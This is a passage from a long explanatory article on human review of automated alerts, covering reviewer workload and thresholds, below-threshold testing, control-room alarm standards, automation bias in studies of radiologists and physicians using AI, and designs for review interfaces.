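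This happens because the reviewer can't use idle time from a quiet morning in a busy afternoon, so a backlog clears only as fast as the reviewer's spare capacity allows. After a burst of ten extra alerts, a reviewer with room for one more per hour needs about ten hours to catch up, and a reviewer with room for only 0.2 more per hour needs about fifty. If alerts arrive at least as fast as the reviewer can handle them, the formula no longer applies because there is no stable average, and the queue tends to grow for as long as the overload lasts.

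A big team that shares one queue copes better with random variation than a single reviewer does, but it still needs spare capacity for surges. The 17 reviewers at the invented service can handle 1,020 alerts a day and receive 1,009, which leaves room for 11 more. If news of a shooting leads thousands of users to talk about guns and adds 500 false alerts in one day, the team will need about 45 days to clear them. So 17 is the minimum, and a service should hire more if delays matter.

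Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App, had a backlog of about 18,000 transaction monitoring alerts in 2018 and over 169,000 by 2020, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* (2025). A backlog can grow that much in two years if new alerts outnumber reviews by only about 200 a day. The department blamed Block partly for failing to predict how Cash App's growing customer base would affect alerts and staffing, and said that new monitoring tools had added to the number of alerts.

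Under Block's procedures, analysts had 60 days from an alert to recommend whether to report the customer. The department found that between February 2021 and September 2022, investigations started an average of 70 days after the alert, and Block filed reports an average of 129 days after it. Some reports took over a year. During these delays, potentially criminal activity could continue on the platform. Block agreed to pay $40 million to settle these and other findings.

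AI agents that act at machine speed could make surges worse. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) include among their concerns that oversight could become overloaded before people can intervene.

### Choices when there are too many alerts

The quickest remedy is to raise the threshold. Suppose the invented service tries three settings:

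| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Alerts a day | Precision | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 0.5% | about 5,010 | 0.2% | 84 |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | about 1,009 | 0.9% | 17 |
| High | 70% | 0.01% | about 107 | 6.5% | 2 |

Moving from the middle to the high threshold cuts the reviewers needed from 17 to 2 and improves precision sevenfold. However, the system then fails to flag two more dangerous accounts a day, and reviewers cannot tell this from the queue. Even two perfect reviewers would find only 7 dangerous accounts a day at the high threshold, slightly fewer than the 7.2 that 17 fallible reviewers find at the middle one. The high threshold may still be acceptable if the danger is spam, but much less so if it is murder.

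Regulators may ask for the reasoning behind a threshold. Using data from one of its two suppliers, Block raised alerts on Bitcoin transactions only when more than 1% of the receiving wallet's exposure was to wallets connected to terrorism, and blocked transactions automatically only above 10%. The New York State Department of Financial Services pointed out that sending any amount to such wallets is illegal and objected that Block had no risk-based analysis to support a threshold above zero.

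Hiring more reviewers leaves the detector's sensitivity unchanged, but it takes time and can make a bad detector harder to notice. When the queue is short, managers have less reason to ask why 99% of the alerts are harmless.

Ranking alerts by risk puts the worst-looking cases first, but if the team never reaches the bottom of the list, the ranking works like a higher threshold that nobody has formally approved. The average wait can look short if managers count only the alerts that reviewers opened. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) reports that a model tested at DNB Bank in Norway cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases, so it presumably missed the other 20%. The ranking criteria also matter. Analysts in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* warned against dismissing alerts just because little money had moved, since the flagged accounts often turned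 bad within a few weeks.

Grouping related alerts into one case saves repeated reading and can reveal a pattern. Block filed one report that covered 91 people with 16,811 accounts and 19,518 transactions, worth $1.6 million in total. The average transaction was about $82, so few would have raised concern on their own. But a reviewer who opens a case with 30 similar alerts may read only the first three and miss the one that mentions a date.

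An organisation can also cap the number of alerts, as U.S. Bank did to suit its staffing. A cap makes the workload predictable, but the effective threshold then varies with the number of accounts that look dangerous. If that number doubles one day, the cap stays the same, so the system discards more alerts when there may be more to find.

Another option is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. A crude version at the invented service would send an account to a reviewer only after a second alert. If the two alerts were independent, about 8 dangerous accounts and one harmless one would remain, and precision would rise to 89%. But they wouldn't be independent, because a crime novelist who triggers the detector one day will probably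 trigger it again the next. Waiting also gives a real attacker another day.

Conklin and colleagues suggest adjusting the alert threshold to the reviewer's workload. Their example is a sailor who monitors a submarine's computer network along with other duties. The software would hold back low-value alerts when the sailor is busy, but send more through when the submarine's communications are open to attack, because the busiest moments can also be the most dangerous. This is still a proposal, and they say that someone has to calibrate the rules against records of how people perform. They also warn that attackers could influence the volume of alerts, which is a good reason not to raise the threshold automatically when alerts pile up.

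### Testing below the threshold

An organisation can check what its threshold is hiding, but a purely random check is close to useless when danger is rare. At the invented service, 998,991 accounts a day raise no alert and only one of them is dangerous. Testers therefore look just under the threshold, where missed cases should be most concentrated. Banks often call this below-the-line testing. If the service raises alerts at a score of 0.80, the test could go like this:

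1. Choose a band below the threshold, such as 0.70 to 0.80, and count the accounts in it. Say there are 30,000 in a month.
2. Draw a random sample of a size fixed in advance, such as 300. Letting staff choose would tilt the sample towards cases that look interesting, or quick.
3. Put these cases in the ordinary queue with nothing to show that they scored lower. Reviewers who know where a case came from will probably expect to find nothing.
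4. Have a more experienced person re-examine whatever the reviewers escalate. Reviewers who wrongly escalate 5% of harmless cases will pick out about 15 of the 300 even if none is dangerous.
5. Scale up the confirmed cases to the whole band. Three in 300 would suggest about 300 dangerous accounts in the band that month.
6. Compare that rate with the precision of alerts just above the threshold. If the two are similar, the organisation should lower the threshold or write down why it won't.
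7. Repeat the test regularly, and whenever the detector or its users change.

The result in step 5 would be alarming, because a detector with 90% sensitivity should catch 270 dangerous accounts a month and miss about 30. If it is missing 300, its sensitivity is about 47%. But that estimate is based on only three cases, and the true number in the band could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 870, so the next step should be a larger sample.

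If the testers find no dangerous accounts in 300 cases, such accounts could still make up as much as 1% of the band, at 95% confidence. That is slightly more than the 0.9% precision of the alert queue. Lowering this upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases, or 300 hours of reading. Because the reviewers miss a fifth of the dangerous accounts they read, both true limits are somewhat higher.

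The test can't find dangerous accounts that the detector scores very low, such as those of people who plan an attack in slang it doesn't recognise. Organisations need other sources for these. When staff learn of a dangerous user from a victim or the police, for example, they can look up how the detector scored that account. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* likewise relies on outside tips, intelligence from other institutions and audits of highly ranked activity to recover laundering that its detector doesn't flag. In Conklin and colleagues' proposal, the software records everything it hides from the sailor, and people must periodically review a sample.

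### What control rooms learned about alarms

Oil refineries and chemical plants have dealt with excessive alarms for decades and probably have the most developed rules for limiting them. Those rules stem partly from an explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. Staff had faced a barrage of alarms for the previous five hours, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guide from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had 275 alarms to deal with, which left them less than five seconds for each one even if they split the alarms evenly.

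The main British guide, EEMUA 191, comes from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, whose current edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The American standard is ISA-18.2, and the international one is IEC 62682, which the International Electrotechnical Commission reissued in a second edition (IEC (2022)). IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) brings their benchmarks together:

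| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Mix of low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% | A much larger share of high-priority alarms |

An alarm flood begins when an operator gets more than about ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The target is one alarm per ten minutes because an operator needs roughly that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant recover.

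Many plants have found the target hard to meet. In a survey of 37 operator consoles, *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) found that about a third met it in normal operation and about a quarter had one to two alarms per ten minutes. One alarm every ten minutes adds up to 72 in a 12-hour shift. After an incident at an Esso plant, investigators counted 8,500 in one shift, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* says that meeting EEMUA 191 may require cutting alarms roughly tenfold.

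Plants make these cuts through alarm rationalisation, a review of whether each alarm is needed. The company first writes an "alarm philosophy" that defines what deserves an alarm and how to set priorities. Specialists from several disciplines then go through the alarms, with feedback from the operators, and record the reason for each one they keep. Under HSE's principles, every alarm needs a defined response, and the operator must have time to carry it out before things get worse. Teams short of time can start with "bad actors", alarms that go off repeatedly for no good reason. They can also test a proposed change on the past month or year of alarms before submitting it for formal approval.

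A chat service or a bank could apply much of this to its detector's rules. For each rule, it could write down what the reviewer should do about an alert and how soon. If nobody can name an action, the rule's alerts should probably go into a report instead of a queue. The benchmarks are harder to transfer, and the IChemE Safety Centre tells other industries to adjust them. A plant operator's alarms interrupt other work, while reading alerts may be a reviewer's whole job. Plants also have instruments that can often confirm a fault, whereas a chat reviewer has to judge what someone meant. A rule that produces 99 false alerts for every true one might look like a bad actor in a refinery, but it would be slightly better than average at the invented service.

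Plants also plan for days when the limits fail. *Principles for alarm systems design* recommends a set of "key alarms", including all the important safety-related ones, that stay visible and usable even in an overload. It distinguishes this from filtering, which hides a signal from the operator throughout the system. A review team could likewise reserve a separate queue and a few reviewers for its most serious alerts, so that 500 alerts about a news story don't delay one about a named victim.

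Safety engineers are cautious about how much protection an alarm and a person provide together. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* credits what it calls a low-integrity alarm function, together with the operator's response, with reducing risk by a factor of up to ten, which assumes they fail at least one time in ten. The invented service catches 72% of its dangerous accounts, so it would reduce its risk by a factor of only about 3.6 even if every escalation led to action in time.

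## How well people judge alerts

The calculations for the invented chat service assumed that reviewers recognise 80% of the true alerts and wrongly escalate 5% of the false ones. Real reviewers can do much better or much worse, depending on what they can see and what kind of alerts they have handled before. They may act on a false alert or dismiss a true one.

Psychologists usually study these errors separately. Research on automation bias covers people who trust a machine too much. They may also assume nothing is wrong when it gives no alert, as when a pilot overlooks a fault because no warning light came on. Research on false alarms and on searches for rare objects covers people who have mostly stopped expecting to find anything.

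### Following a wrong suggestion

A well-known experiment from 2023 used mammograms and a simulated AI. Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and his colleagues asked 27 radiologists to give 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard code that helps doctors decide what to do next. Beside each mammogram was a category that supposedly came from an AI system. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

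| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. The table doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions. The correct suggestions may have helped them, in which case the drop overstates the harm from the wrong ones.

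In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they judged the same cases with a commercial AI product. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers found to between five and six.

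The readers correctly cleared 39% of the 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked as suspicious, up from 21% without the AI, so they didn't simply obey the software. The AI may have made them less willing to recall a patient, whether or not she had cancer, which could explain both results. But every reader did the AI round second, and no group read the cases twice without AI, so the study can't rule out an effect of repetition.

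Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers fixed their gaze slightly less often on the cancers the AI had missed, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. That drop of about 6% seems too small to fully explain why readers missed cancers. Some may have looked at the right spot but dismissed what they saw. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade press report on the full study, calls the study a pilot and quotes the researchers' advice to interpret the results "with consideration".

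Alert reviewers face a similar problem when they have to look beyond the flagged item. If a chat detector highlights a question about a rifle, the reviewer may skim an unhighlighted message that names a date.

Chatbots can mislead even doctors trained to use them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

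That average covers all six cases, three of which had unaltered advice. If the errors did no harm on those three, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial that tested a remedy, using planted errors and the newer ChatGPT-5.1.

Research on rare blood diseases also suggests that misleading AI answers stop doctors from improving their own. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports an odds ratio of about 46, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to almost 5,900. The study supports the direction of the effect, but the interval is too wide to give a useful estimate of its size.

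Some review errors have less to do with trust in AI than with the effort of correcting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had supposedly suggested. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra work or when they had a more favourable view of AI. In an alert queue, either dismissing or escalating could be the easier option. If dismissing an alert takes one click and escalating it takes a written report, tired reviewers will probably dismiss too many.

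The EDPS points out that fear of blame may also make people hesitate to override a system, in case it later turns out to have been right. It also describes a "classic case of automation bias" in Durham, England, where police used a program called HART to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the program, though it may often have been right.

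### Biased advice that people often ignored

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In the experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each made 12 choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan, and they often went against the AI's recommendations.

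The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done many sums or repaid a lot. About a third of the professionals chose without help, another third had advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest had advice from a "fair" AI that left both out.

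Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, and as a group they earned no more than the people who worked without it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

The advice still affected who the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women over men. With the fair AI, that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. An organisation that checks only how often its reviewers disagree with the software could easily miss this effect. Reviewers can reject much of the software's advice and still pass on its bias, because a small influence in the same direction adds up over thousands of decisions.

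Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. This is discouraging for the AI Act's approach of keeping reviewers aware of automation bias, although the warning was about the AI's bias and not about participants' own tendency to over-rely on it.

The experiment has clear limits as a model of safety alerts, because the professionals had only a few euros at stake and choosing the faster adder is very different from judging a threat. They said they wanted feedback on whether decisions had been correct and better guidance on when to override the AI.

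### Why people dismiss alerts that are right

People who see many false alarms learn to ignore alarms, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Conklin and colleagues describe how it could develop on their submarine. A sailor's screen lists signs of a real intrusion next to notices about old printer firmware. Some of the alerts concern faults that only a depot can repair, and others will never clear. The sailor learns which types are nearly always harmless and closes them without much thought. They call this inference rational given the history of false alerts, but catastrophic when a rare true one arrives. They also cite hospital research showing that the cry-wolf effect measurably slows the response to real events.

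A reviewer at the invented chat service would have good reason to make the same inference. Each reviewer reads about 60 alerts a day, of which 0.9% are true, or about one true alert every two days. On nearly three days out of five, a reviewer will see no true alerts, and they may not recognise the true ones when they come.

People can also ignore good advice even when its source has no history of false alarms. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six cases, either with a large language model and their usual resources or with the usual resources alone. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

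Even without a detector, people searching for targets miss a much larger share of them when the targets are rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues showed this, which is called the prevalence effect, in 2005. It is a concern for people who look for weapons in luggage X-rays or tumours in scans.

Reducing the number of harmless cases may not help much. In comments reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe assumed that about 0.4% of North American women have cancer at screening. If AI safely removed half of the mammograms, the share among the rest would rise only to 0.8%. A radiologist would still read about 125 mammograms for each one with cancer.

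Some of this reluctance to report a rare target is sensible. A reviewer who wants to minimise total harm should escalate an alert when:

strength of evidence > (harmless alerts ÷ dangerous alerts) × (cost of a wrong escalation ÷ cost of a wrong dismissal)

A conversation's strength as evidence is how many times more likely a dangerous user would be to produce it than a harmless one. The invented service has about 1,000 harmless alerts for every 9 dangerous ones. If missing an attacker and bothering a harmless user are equally bad, the conversation has to be about 111 times more likely from a dangerous user to justify acting on the alert. If missing an attacker is 100 times worse, the ratio only has to be about 1.1, so almost any real sign of danger should be enough.

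Reviewers are right to dismiss more alerts as true ones become rarer. But they shouldn't dismiss more than the relative harm of missed problems and false alarms justifies, and they should still read each alert properly, however those harms compare. An organisation that has never told its reviewers how bad it considers each kind of error can't easily tell whether they are dismissing too many alerts.

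### When a high override rate is correct

Hospitals often find that doctors override most of the medication warnings from their prescribing software. Whether this is careless depends on how many of the warnings were right. In the hospital studies that Conklin and colleagues cite, 85% to 99.4% of alarms were invalid, so a nurse who judged every alarm correctly would have dismissed the same share.

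Suppose a hospital's software gives two doctors 1,000 warnings each, and 100 of each doctor's warnings are right:

| | Wrong warnings overridden | Right warnings overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% |
| Doctor B | 810 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 90% |

A hospital can't distinguish a doctor who judges every warning correctly from one whose responses are no better than random unless someone reviews a sample of overridden warnings and decides which warnings were correct. Alerts about patients who may be deteriorating need the same review, but they are harder to judge because a nurse who responds to a true alert may prevent the emergency that would have confirmed it. Reviewers who count only the emergencies that happened would then classify that alert as false.

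A low override rate is just as ambiguous, since doctors will accept nearly every warning if the software is excellent or if they have stopped thinking about the warnings.

### Call screeners who departed from wrong scores

Some of the best evidence in favour of human review comes from a software fault. Staff on the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to send for investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that summarised hundreds of items of official data as a risk score from 1 to 20. A fault caused the tool to miscalculate some inputs, often by wrongly reading them as zero. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

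De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. They examined 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate. The tool clearly influenced the workers, who investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived but shifted towards the high-risk ones.

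When the displayed score was too low, workers often made the right decision anyway. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. The investigators who visited the families seem to have agreed with them. They opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

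The workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. If a child's score for predicted risk of removal from home reached 18, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Workers investigated 66% of all reports with this label. They investigated a smaller share of those labelled by mistake, but still most of them (57%). De-Arteaga and colleagues found no similarly clear pattern for overestimates below the top range of scores.

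The workers could do this because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records in the county's data system, which still showed the correct history even when the tool had misread it. They also had time to look. Many had learned the job before the tool existed, so they already knew how to decide from the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether newer staff would do as well.

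The screen showed a score without reasons. Showing the inputs might have helped workers notice the false zeros, or it might have made them trust the summary and stop checking the records. The county didn't test this, so the effect is unknown.

The study has limitations. The "correct" score was the model's recalculated prediction, which could be wrong about a child. Some scores also changed because the facts of a case changed after the call, for instance when investigators identified a different adult as the perpetrator. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered much less than the fault.

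The workers may not have noticed that a score was wrong. Someone who hears a frightening call and sees an ordinary score may just act on the call. This protects the child equally well, but it doesn't help anyone find the fault. Similarly, good reviewers on a safety team could correct a broken detector's mistakes case by case for months while nobody fixes the detector.

Gaube and colleagues write that catching a system's errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the person is and whether the available interventions work. All three conditions were fairly favorable for the Allegheny workers. A fraud analyst who sees only a score and an amount has much less information for judging an alert.

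### Whether people and AI do better together

The mammography results above concern cases where the AI was wrong, but AI can still help over all cases. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) concludes that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support and spent more of their time looking at suspicious areas. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, cites a July 2026 study in which AI brought general radiologists closer to the cancer detection rate of breast specialists. He presents this as the opposite of the result from Taib and colleagues, published a week earlier, and thinks the results differ because of who was reading with the AI.

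The two results are compatible even if the readers are identical. Suppose the AI flags 90 out of 100 cancers, and readers' sensitivity falls by 32 percentage points on the 10 it misses, as it did in the British test. The readers then miss about three more cancers, but they will still find more overall if the AI raises their sensitivity on the other 90 by more than 3.6 points. With a weaker AI, the gain needed is much larger. In the British test set, the AI flagged only 26 of the 40 cancers, so readers would need to gain about 17 points on those 26 to make up for the loss on the other 14.

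The broadest evidence on this question comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well AI performed alone and how well the two performed together. Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

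People working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When the task was to choose between fixed options, as in most alert review, the loss was 0.27. When the task was to create something, such as text or images, there was a gain of 0.19, but it wasn't statistically significant.

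What mattered most was who was better alone. If it was the person, the combination beat both by 0.46. If it was the AI, adding the person made things worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, in which the AI was 73% accurate at both:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
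| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. The participants could recognise birds, so they could spot a wrong answer about one, but they had little idea what a fake review looked like.

Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average, which is a problem for the many proposals that rely on one or the other.

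It is unclear how much of this applies to alert queues. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after getting input from an AI, so both usually judged the same case. In a safety team, a detector might scan a million accounts, which no person could do, and a reviewer then reads the thousand it flags. Vaccaro and colleagues included only tasks that people and AI could each do alone, and just three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each in advance. Those three showed a gain of 0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to tell whether dividing the work this way helps or hurts.

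The comparison does apply at the moment of review. If a reviewer judges a flagged conversation better than the detector does, the review should improve the result. It was easy to assume that reviewers were better when detectors were keyword lists. That assumption is less safe now that the detector may be a large AI model that has read the same conversation, and the experiments in the meta-analysis are too old to show how reviewers compare with such a model. A company could find out by having both judge the same sample of alerts and comparing their answers with those of a panel of experts.

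*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) discusses the same meta-analysis and argues that research on people working with AI should explicitly address human learning. People who find out whether their decisions were right may learn when the AI tends to be wrong. Experiments without this feedback can't measure how well people would do with that practice.

### From the laboratory to a real queue

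Researchers fill their tests with dangerous cases because the tests would otherwise include too few of them. In the British mammography study, 40 of the 60 cases were cancers. If 0.4% of mammograms showed cancer, as in Wolfe's figure, each reader would have had to read about 10,000 to see that many. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand also used a high share of cancers in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), with equal numbers of women with and without cancer, to study how high prevalence and AI affect readers.

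Tests like these provide good evidence that a wrong suggestion can change an expert's mind, especially when the same people judge the same cases with and without it, but they don't reliably show how often this happens at work. Reviewers' sensitivity is likely to be lower in a real queue than in the test, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

The AI also makes far more mistakes in these tests than a good product would. In the 2023 mammography experiment, three in ten of the later suggestions were wrong, as were half the suggestions given to the misled physicians in Pakistan. Participants who notice an error early may become more careful, while someone who has used nearly error-free software for a year has less reason to be. Conklin and colleagues cite research finding that complacency grows when a system's reliability stays constant and people have several things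 to do at once. Laboratory tests could therefore underestimate automation bias towards a reliable system.

In a typical alert queue, by contrast, reviewers are more likely to dismiss a true alert than to believe a false one. At the invented chat service, more than 99% of alerts are false, so reviewers learn every day that the detector is wrong when it raises an alert. The money mule detector, with a yield of 89%, is usually right, so a bank that uses it should worry more about analysts who agree too easily. If a bank runs both kinds of detector, an analyst who moves between the queues will bring habits from one to the other.

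Reviewers often never learn whether they judged a case correctly, whereas a researcher running an experiment knows the right answer to every case. The Allegheny workers had colleagues who visited the families they referred, but nobody visited the families they screened out. If a worker had wrongly dismissed a report, the most likely way to find out was another call about the same child. A chat reviewer who dismisses a real threat may not get even a second alert, because the user can stop talking about it.

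## Designs that make review better or worse

The Allegheny call screeners could see the original records and had time to read them. An organisation can give its reviewers the same access and time. It can also decide the order in which they see the evidence, how long they work without a break and who checks their verdicts. Few of these measures have been tested in good trials. The best evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden and baggage screening at airports, which are not much like judging a threat in a chat.

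### Evidence before the score, or after it

A reviewer who sees the software's score first may look for reasons to agree with it. One remedy is to show the evidence, have the reviewer record a provisional judgement, and only then reveal the score. The EDPS says this delay can reduce automation bias, and suggests recording a prior decision for tasks that aren't urgent. The organisation can also compare the provisional and final judgements to see how often the score changes a reviewer's mind, and in which direction.

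Even when other information is hidden from them, reviewers know that every case in an alert queue scored above the threshold. The organisation could hide this only by mixing in events that raised no alert, as it does in below-threshold testing.

The Swedish mammography trial MASAI showed radiologists part of the AI software's output early and part of it late. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the set-up. Nearly 106,000 women had mammograms between April 2021 and December 2022. For a random half of them, radiologists used software that scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, and they could see the score before they started reading. The software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier examinations, but these marks stayed hidden, and radiologists were told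 to switch them on only at the end.

Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed the score early to create a "beneficial bias", in which radiologists are quicker to recall a woman from a group where cancer is common and slower to recall one from a group where it is rare. This is sound because weaker evidence should be enough when dangerous cases are more common. The marks, however, tell the radiologist where to look, and someone who starts with them may neglect the rest of the image. A chat service could copy this order by showing the alert's risk band first and the highlighted sentences last. But MASAI didn't compare this order with any other, so it can't show that this one is best.

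### Explanations, confidence scores and written reasons

An explanation can help a reviewer spot the software's mistake or persuade them to accept it. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. The clinicians' accuracy fell significantly when the software recommended the wrong treatment and gave a limited, easily understood explanation. But the EDPS cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggesting that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias.

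The difference may be whether the reviewer can check the explanation. A reviewer can verify "The user named a date in the fourth message" in a few seconds, whereas "Elevated threat language" sounds like a reason but doesn't identify anything to look up.

Confidence scores let reviewers focus on the cases where the software's confidence is lowest. This fails when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong result. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined 1,254 breast cancers and found that the AI had given 26 of them its lowest risk score. A radiologist who started with the borderline cases would have reached those 26 last, if at all.

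Some organisations also make reviewers write down their reasons. The usual mistake is to require reasons for only one verdict, which makes the other easier to choose. It would be better to require a sentence for either verdict that names a piece of evidence, because "low risk, no concerns" could be written about any case. If this added one minute per alert, the invented chat service would need almost three more reviewers a day. It is unclear whether writing reasons improves the verdict or only documents it, so a service could try the rule on half its queue first.

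### What reviewers say they need

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with grading experience 82 student answers that an AI model had marked. The participants had 20 minutes to check them, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by re-marking every answer themselves and comparing the results. They later called this inefficient, and many found the work frustrating or boring.

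The participants then designed better interfaces on paper. They wanted to know exactly what their job was, how the AI reached its marks and where it was weak. They also wanted their work to matter and to be able to talk to colleagues about odd cases. Two groups removed the choice to accept or reject each answer and left only a button to finish the task, because the choice drew them back into marking everything. Another idea was to start "where they need me most", with the answers the AI was least confident about.

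These requests came from 12 people aged 20 to 32, and Faas and colleagues didn't test whether the designs helped anyone catch more errors. Removing the accept button makes sense for a human on the loop, who looks for patterns in decisions the software has already made, but not for a queue where nothing happens until a person decides. There, the reviewer's job is to judge each case afresh and give every alert a verdict. The participants' confusion about their role is still a useful warning. Someone told to "oversee" 82 decisions in 20 minutes can't tell whether to judge each one or sample them, and the employer should decide which before setting the time limit.

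One participant looked for answers that had received too many points and felt guilty about lowering students' marks. Another looked for students the AI had wrongly failed and enjoyed the work more. People who review safety alerts may likewise prefer corrections that feel kind, such as dismissing false alerts about harmless users.

### Shift length, quotas and feedback

The EU limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray image inspection at a time, although there is little evidence on how their performance changes over time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study in which the detection rate of working screeners under high workload dropped by 2% after ten minutes, then fell faster as the shift went on. A sensible limit therefore depends on workload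 as well as duration.

A twenty-minute limit would be a poor fit for a chat reviewer, who might read only three cases in that time. A service could find its own limit by comparing how many test cases its reviewers catch in each hour of a shift.

Quotas can undo any gain from shorter shifts. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's social security agency used an automated system known as Robodebt to compare benefit claims with tax records and issue debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS says many processed them without proper review, partly because targets rewarded the number issued. A reviewer at the invented service has six minutes per alert. Raising the daily target from 60 alerts to 90 would cut this to four minutes, and managers would see higher productivity even if the verdicts got worse.

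Feedback on outcomes is easier to provide, but it tends to cover mostly the cases that reviewers act on. Radiologists in the Swedish trial learned what happened to the women they recalled. The group with AI had detected 20% more cancers than the other group at an interim count of 80,000 women, and 29% more by the end. Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists may have learned to work with the software and to trust it more. Chance could also explain the rise, since *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a plausible range at the interim count of no difference to 50% more cancers.

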